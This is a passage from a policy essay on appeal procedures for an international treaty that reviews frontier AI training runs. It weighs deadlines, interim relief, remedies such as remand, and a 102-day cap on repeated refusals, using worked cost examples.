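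Suppose an AI agency can check ten applications in 30 days and receives 25. Tacit approval would let 15 training runs start unchecked, while tacit denial would leave 15 companies to appeal unexplained refusals. A transfer would avoid both results only if the agency had reserve reviewers, perhaps on loan from neutral countries.

Transfer to new reviewers is the best of the three options for AI, because neither the public nor the developer suffers for the first reviewers' delay. The treaty should pause the deadline while the developer owes an answer, so that it can't get new reviewers by stalling, and should require that they be chosen by lot. The new reviewers might have 14 days. If they also missed their deadline, the training run would count as refused and the developer could appeal.

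### What may happen during an appeal

WTO panels cannot order a government to suspend a disputed measure while a case is pending. Olympic panels can grant temporary relief, and they consider whether the applicant would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, how likely it is to win, and whether its interests outweigh the other side's. In a dispute over a training run, both sides could claim irreparable harm, since the applicant would find it hard to regain a lost lead and the other side would find it hard to have a released model withdrawn.

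The simplest rule is to halt training while the panel reviews a refusal. This favors a hostile rival, who gains a month from any refusal, even one the panel later overturns. A reckless developer could try to get around the rule by splitting the training run into pieces below the reporting threshold.

A full stop can still be worth the cost. In the example, the 90-day wait cost $1.55 billion. For a model that could cause $1 trillion in damage, the stop would break even if it reduced the chance of that damage by about 0.16 percentage points. This calculation leaves out the value of the lead, which nobody can estimate well.

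The panel could instead allow a capped or monitored run. If the developer won its appeal, it could continue training from the saved partial model, so the work would not be wasted. But if the full run takes 60 days and the cap allows a tenth of the computation, the developer gains at most six days. A reckless developer could secretly use the partial model, or better algorithms could make its model dangerous well before the cap. A rival with inspectors on site could copy the training methods or keep demanding pauses. A cap is safe enough only when the agency has already approved similar runs of that size, and the developer should have to delete the partial model if it loses the appeal.

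A third option is to permit only preparation. The company could clean its data, improve security, and run small tests below the threshold, while its main cluster served customers with existing models. A reckless developer might disguise training as testing, so inspectors would need to measure the computation used. A rival might object that each test was part of the forbidden run, but a FLOP limit would settle most of these disputes. Permitting only preparation is the best default. A company with five weeks of preparation left might lose almost no time during a 30-day appeal, although one ready to start would lose the whole month.

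### Four remedies

If the panel finds the refusal unjustified, it could approve the run itself, award money, authorize retaliation, or send the case back for a new decision.

Approval by the panel is the fastest remedy. It makes sense if the reviewers had only one objection and a new measurement has disproved it. For example, a recount might find 12 forbidden texts when the limit is 20. Otherwise, the training run may be dangerous even though the reviewers failed to prove it.

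Money cannot restore a lost lead, and the size of the loss would be hard to prove. The investors behind the Nova Scotia quarry won only a small fraction of their claim because their loss was hard to prove. If a treaty set damages at the hire price, a month's delay in the example would cost $518 million. A government might think that a small price for holding back its main competitor, while a small agency could not afford to pay it even once. An honest reviewer might also approve a dangerous run to avoid the bill. Damages would be more defensible if only the rival state had to pay, and only after proof of bad faith.

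Retaliation works reasonably well in trade, where the threat is often enough. Reich estimates that losing governments complied in about 80% of cases without the complainant requesting permission to retaliate. But 26 of the 38 requests targeted the United States, and more than a third of the complainants that had won against it made such a request. Retaliation is therefore least reliable against powerful states, which are also the most likely to block a competitor's AI.

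The form of retaliation also matters for safety. If China wrongly blocked an American training run, the United States could refuse a Chinese run in return, but this would not give the American company its model. Letting the company start its run without approval would help it but could release a dangerous model. Tariffs would be safer because they would pressure China without changing who may train what.

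Remand is better when the harm could not be undone. It removes a badly justified decision but keeps the run on hold until someone has properly checked it. In the earlier example of 100 refusals, a panel that examined the evidence overturned 15 political refusals and 2 honest ones, and on average 0.2 of those 17 runs would have caused serious harm. If new reviewers caught nine out of ten harmful runs, remand would reduce that figure to 0.02, but about 17 harmless runs would wait 14 more days. Even if each of them kept 100,000 accelerators idle, the delay would cost about $4 billion, or roughly $23 billion for each harmful run prevented. That is cheap for a model that could cause a catastrophe but probably not for a small translation model, so the panel should be more willing to approve runs of the second kind itself.

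The new reviewers must not have taken part in the first decision and should take no instructions from either the rival or the applicant state. They should receive the original data and test results, but should see the first team's conclusions only after writing their own. This requires an international agency with enough staff for a second review team. Under MIRI's November agreement, a remand would only send the case to another inspector from the same government.

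### When remand becomes denial

Reviewers can respond to a remand by refusing again for new reasons. After losing the 1943 *Chenery* case, the US Securities and Exchange Commission reached the same result with a better explanation, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1947. This can be legitimate, because a correct decision may be badly justified the first time. But a rival could also delay a training run indefinitely by refusing it repeatedly, each time for a new reason.

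If the first review and the first appeal take 30 days each, and every later review and appeal takes 14, the first round takes 60 days and each further round adds 28. After six further rounds the company would have waited 228 days, longer than a seven-month lead, even if it had won every appeal.

A treaty could prevent this by allowing only one remand. The new reviewers would have to raise all their objections at once, and a second appeal would cover only those objections. If the panel overturned the second refusal too, the decision would pass from the agency to three neutral experts whom the treaty's members had chosen in advance. The experts would have 14 days to make a final decision and could still refuse a run they judged too dangerous.

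The longest possible route would then take 102 days: 30 for the review, 30 for the appeal, 14 for the new review, 14 for the second appeal and 14 for the experts. That is 48% of a seven-month lead and more than all of a three-month one. The objection is therefore partly right, since a rival could still gain about ten weeks from an unjustified refusal. But it would gain that much only if a second team of reviewers, chosen without its influence, also refused approval without justification.

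The limit also helps keep states in the treaty. Finke recommends letting a state withdraw from an agreement on AI limits with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which a company has built a frontier data center. If appeals took as long as they do at the WTO, a state whose developer had been refused could leave the treaty and start the training run years before it received a ruling. With a 102-day limit, it would receive the ruling before its notice expired.
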